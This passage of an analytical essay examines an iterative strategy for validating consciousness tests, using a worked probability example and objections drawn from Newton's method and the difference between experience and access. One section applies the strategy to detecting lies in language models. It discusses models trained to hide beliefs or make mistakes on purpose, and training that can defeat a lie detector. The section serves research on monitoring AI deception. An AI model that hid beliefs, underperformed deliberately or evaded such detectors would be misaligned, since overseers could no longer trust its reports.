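Bayne and colleagues suggest developing tests for consciousness and theories of it together, using each to correct the other. They assume that consciousness is a natural kind, meaning that conscious systems share an underlying nature. People first recognised gold, for example, by its colour and softness, and chemists later found that all gold has atomic number 79. They could then identify gold even when it looked unusual, and rule out other yellow metals that resembled it.

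The strategy starts with any test that seems plausible, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the tests on people who can report their experiences. Tests that agree with one another there earn high confidence.
2. Move to a neighbouring population, such as brain-injured patients. Use the earlier confidence as a starting point, add tests that suit the new population, and see which tests still agree.
3. Revise the confidence in each test, both for the new population and for the original one.
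4. Look for an underlying property that explains why the surviving tests agree, and use it to choose or design better tests.
5. Move to a more distant population and repeat.

A hypothetical example shows how a disagreement between two tests changes confidence in each. Suppose that after testing healthy volunteers, researchers are 90% confident that test A detects consciousness in patients and 60% confident that test B does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a working test is always right, that a broken one gives a random result with equal odds of a pass or a fail, that whether one test works doesn't depend on whether the other does, and that half of the patients are conscious. The first patient passes A and fails B.

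| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of a disagreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A works | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Only B works | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Neither works | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.23. Confidence in A is now 0.18 / 0.23, or 78%, and confidence in B is 0.03 / 0.23, or 13%. Confidence in B falls more because researchers trusted it less to begin with. Using the same two tests on more patients wouldn't change these figures, because the tests would disagree half the time under each of the three remaining possibilities.

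A third test can change how confident researchers are in the first two. Suppose they are 80% confident in test C, and the next patient passes A but fails both B and C. Confidence in A drops to 33%, confidence in B recovers to 49%, and confidence in C falls to 58%. Researchers might then reconsider why A did so well in healthy volunteers. It may have been detecting wakefulness, for example.

With real tests, Bayne and colleagues would first ask whether a failure means anything, since a deaf patient will fail any test that uses speech. They acknowledge that researchers will struggle to justify the starting probabilities, but think stating them openly is still an improvement.

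The strategy can also correct people's reports, much as thermometers corrected judgments of temperature by touch. McKilliam gives the example of mental imagery. When people who report having mental imagery imagine a picture, it affects which image they see first in binocular rivalry and how wide their pupils are. They also react more fearfully to scary stories than people who report no imagery. If someone claimed to have vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that they were mistaken about their own experience.

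Researchers could look in animals for abilities that depend on consciousness in humans, such as overriding a habitual response or quickly noticing that a rule has changed. If fish had these abilities but lost them when researchers masked images in the way that makes people unaware of what they are shown, McKilliam would count that as compelling evidence that fish are conscious.

### When the loop converges on the wrong property

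McKilliam doubts that consciousness will be as well behaved as temperature, and explains why with a comparison that Chang suggested in 2017. Newton's method finds where a curve crosses zero by improving a guess:

new guess = old guess − (height of the curve) / (slope of the curve)

For the curve x² − 1, a first guess of 2 leads to 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003, approaching 1. But the curve also crosses zero at −1, so two people who start with almost the same guess can reach different answers. A first guess of 0.1 ends at 1, while −0.1 ends at −1. In both cases, the guesses converge with no sign that another answer exists.

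Researchers who begin by trusting reports may similarly end up measuring whatever makes information available for report, while those who begin by trusting performance may end up measuring perceptual processing. Their disagreement over blindsight would then grow with each round of correction, because each group would treat the other's best evidence as an error. McKilliam suspects that researchers agree more than they seem to about starting with reports, but calls this speculative.

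Even a shared starting point can be wrong. Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, points out that researchers may have misclassified some conscious episodes as unconscious. If people briefly experience many things they can't report, researchers would classify those experiences as unconscious. The property that best separated the two groups would then be access, meaning the availability of information for thought and report. Each new test that agreed with the others would make the misclassification seem better supported. Taylor concludes that the natural kind approach can't distinguish consciousness from access.

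Agreement among the tests can't reveal this kind of error. Researchers need cases where one candidate property is present without the other, as when the paralysed volunteers were aware but had no muscle activity. If no procedure can separate experience from access without first assuming a theory about them, further rounds of correction won't help. It is also less clear what would count as a contradiction. Negro and Mudrik mention that there may be no fact about whether some systems are conscious. If two tests disagreed about such a system, neither would have to be wrong, so their disagreement would be much less useful to researchers than one between thermometers.

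The tests also need to make different errors. In the example, C restored confidence in B only because we assumed the two fail independently. Tests that all use speech wouldn't be independent, so a test that measures how patients sniff in response to smells would be a better addition.

Finally, researchers need populations that differ by small steps. Thermometer makers faced a similar problem at very high temperatures. James Prinsep and Claude Pouillet had built air thermometers from gold and platinum in 1836 to withstand the heat, but Regnault's later comparisons didn't go high enough to show whether such instruments were accurate at those temperatures. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, question where the steps beyond healthy adults should begin. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), reply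 that they aren't sure how much the two groups disagree. A newer proposal, *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, would make revisions depend on explicit judgements of how similar two populations are. That would show readers where a conclusion depends on a large jump, but researchers would still have to decide which similarities matter.

Extending the tests from humans to AI is an especially large step, and consciousness might have a different underlying nature in AI. Bayne and colleagues reply that there is no evidence yet of more than one such nature, so researchers can set the worry aside for now. This isn't very reassuring, because tests developed on humans would be unlikely to detect a different kind of consciousness.

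### Lying and mental disorders

Lying by language models may not be a single phenomenon. Probes that detect one kind of lie often miss others, and researchers disagree about whether a true statement that a model expects to mislead someone is a lie. Two groups could each refine a detector carefully and end up detecting different things, just as Newton's method can reach different solutions from different starting points.

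The other conditions look more promising. Researchers can read a model's reasoning, probe its activations, or test whether a belief affects an unrelated task such as translation, and these methods can fail for different reasons. Several probes that all react to disobedience would not provide the same check. Researchers can also create as many intermediate populations as they like, from models told to lie to models trained to hide a belief, which they cannot do with brain-injured patients. But the step from these models to one that developed a hidden aim on its own is still untested.

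Using mercury to measure temperature doesn't change how it expands, but developers can train a model until a lie detector stops raising alarms. This training may make the model more honest, or it may break the connection between lying and the signal the detector measures. Earlier evidence that the detector works may then no longer apply.

Researchers may revise a label after a detector fails, as Hollinsworth and colleagues proposed for the model trained to make mistakes in maths. Such revisions are a normal part of iteration, but they should count in the detector's favour only if evidence from a method that makes different errors supports them.

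Mental disorders vary in how well they meet the conditions. General paresis met all three. It had one cause, the blood test and the examination of brains could err in different ways, and patients with visible syphilis were a neighbouring population. Autoimmune encephalitis, a brain inflammation that can look like schizophrenia, is a similar success on a smaller scale.

For depression and most schizophrenia, psychiatrists have interviews, relatives' accounts and family studies, whose errors partly differ. They can also study neighbouring populations, such as people with mild symptoms and patients' relatives. However, the cases under each diagnosis may not share a common nature. If depression is only a practical category, iteration can still make it more useful, but psychiatrists with different purposes may refine it in different directions.
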